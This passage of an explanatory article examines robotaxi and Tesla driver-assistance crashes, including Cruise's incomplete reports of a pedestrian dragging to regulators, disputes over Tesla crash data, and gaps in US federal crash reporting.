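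Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The safe state failed because of a wrong measurement. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the taxi should have needed a remote worker's approval before it moved. That would have been a latched stop that only a person could release. Instead, the taxi moved a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote worker had connected to it.

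It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that point, so a system that waited for her to land would have had no time to react. Koopman points out that the taxi had been tracking her and had the Nissan's collision in view. If it had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent still says that the taxi may have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own 0.78-second figure.

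#### What regulators did not see

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. That day Cruise met with the regulator NHTSA and described the crash without mentioning the dragging. Cruise tried to show a 45-second video that included the dragging, but the connection was poor, and the employee playing the video paused it at the impact and never resumed it.

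Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written report left out the dragging, even though the rules required details of what happened after the crash. In an update a week later, Cruise said there was nothing new. It first included the dragging in its report of 3 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, said Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging either. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting with the DMV said they had played the full video. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

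Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Smith (2024) noted that GM was also the law firm's client and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that defers prosecution.

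### Disputes over Tesla's data

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The car was in fact using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable driver-assistance system. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at over 70 mph when it crashed.

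The pedal reading supports Tesla's account. The head of Tesla's self-driving programme had also blamed a fully pressed accelerator, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Tesla published its version four days after the crash, about three weeks before the NTSB's report, according to Covering Katy. A log that showed only the speed and an active driving system would have suggested that the software was at fault. The pedal reading does not settle whether a car should let its driver reach 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

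Outsiders know much less about two fatal crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles struck them from behind, killing both drivers. In its reports to the US regulator, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged and gave the speed as zero. It redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field on where the system is meant to operate, calling them confidential business information.

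A car might stop in its lane because its software detected an obstacle that was not there, which would be a failure of measurement, or because the driver did not respond to warnings, which would be a failure of the safe state. It might also stop because the driver braked, which would be neither. Readers cannot tell which happened from the public versions of the reports. The Dutch regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

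In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In the resulting Benavides case, the plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding data that the car had sent to the company's servers after the crash, and their expert recovered a copy from the car's own computer. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately and argued that the driver alone was at fault, because he had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility.

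### Who controls the data

The manufacturer usually has the most detailed records and the software needed to read them. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB asked Uber to play back the sensor data. Exponent used Cruise's viewing tool and warned that it could not guarantee that the material from Cruise was accurate or complete. Both companies had agreed to cooperate.

An injured person is in a weaker position because US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil suits for damages. The person's lawyers have to obtain the underlying data, often from the company they are suing. If an independent party had held a copy of the data since the day of the crash, the lawyers would depend less on that company. The copy would also protect a manufacturer whose account is correct, as Tesla's appears to be in Katy.

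Regulators who want to look beyond single crashes have a different problem. The 2026 study of Waymo's cars by the research body IIHS also examined the federal reporting system. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, summarises what the researchers found lacking:

- Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and the other companies do not.
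- The database contained hundreds of redundant records.
- About a quarter of the reported crashes did not belong in the comparison, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had taken place.
- Companies reported minor scrapes that a person would never report to the police. About half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

The president of the IIHS concluded that the system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. The missing mileage is the most serious gap because cleaning the data cannot recover it. A company with 20 crashes in 1 million miles looks the same in the federal database as one with 20 in 10 million, although the first crashes ten times as often per mile.
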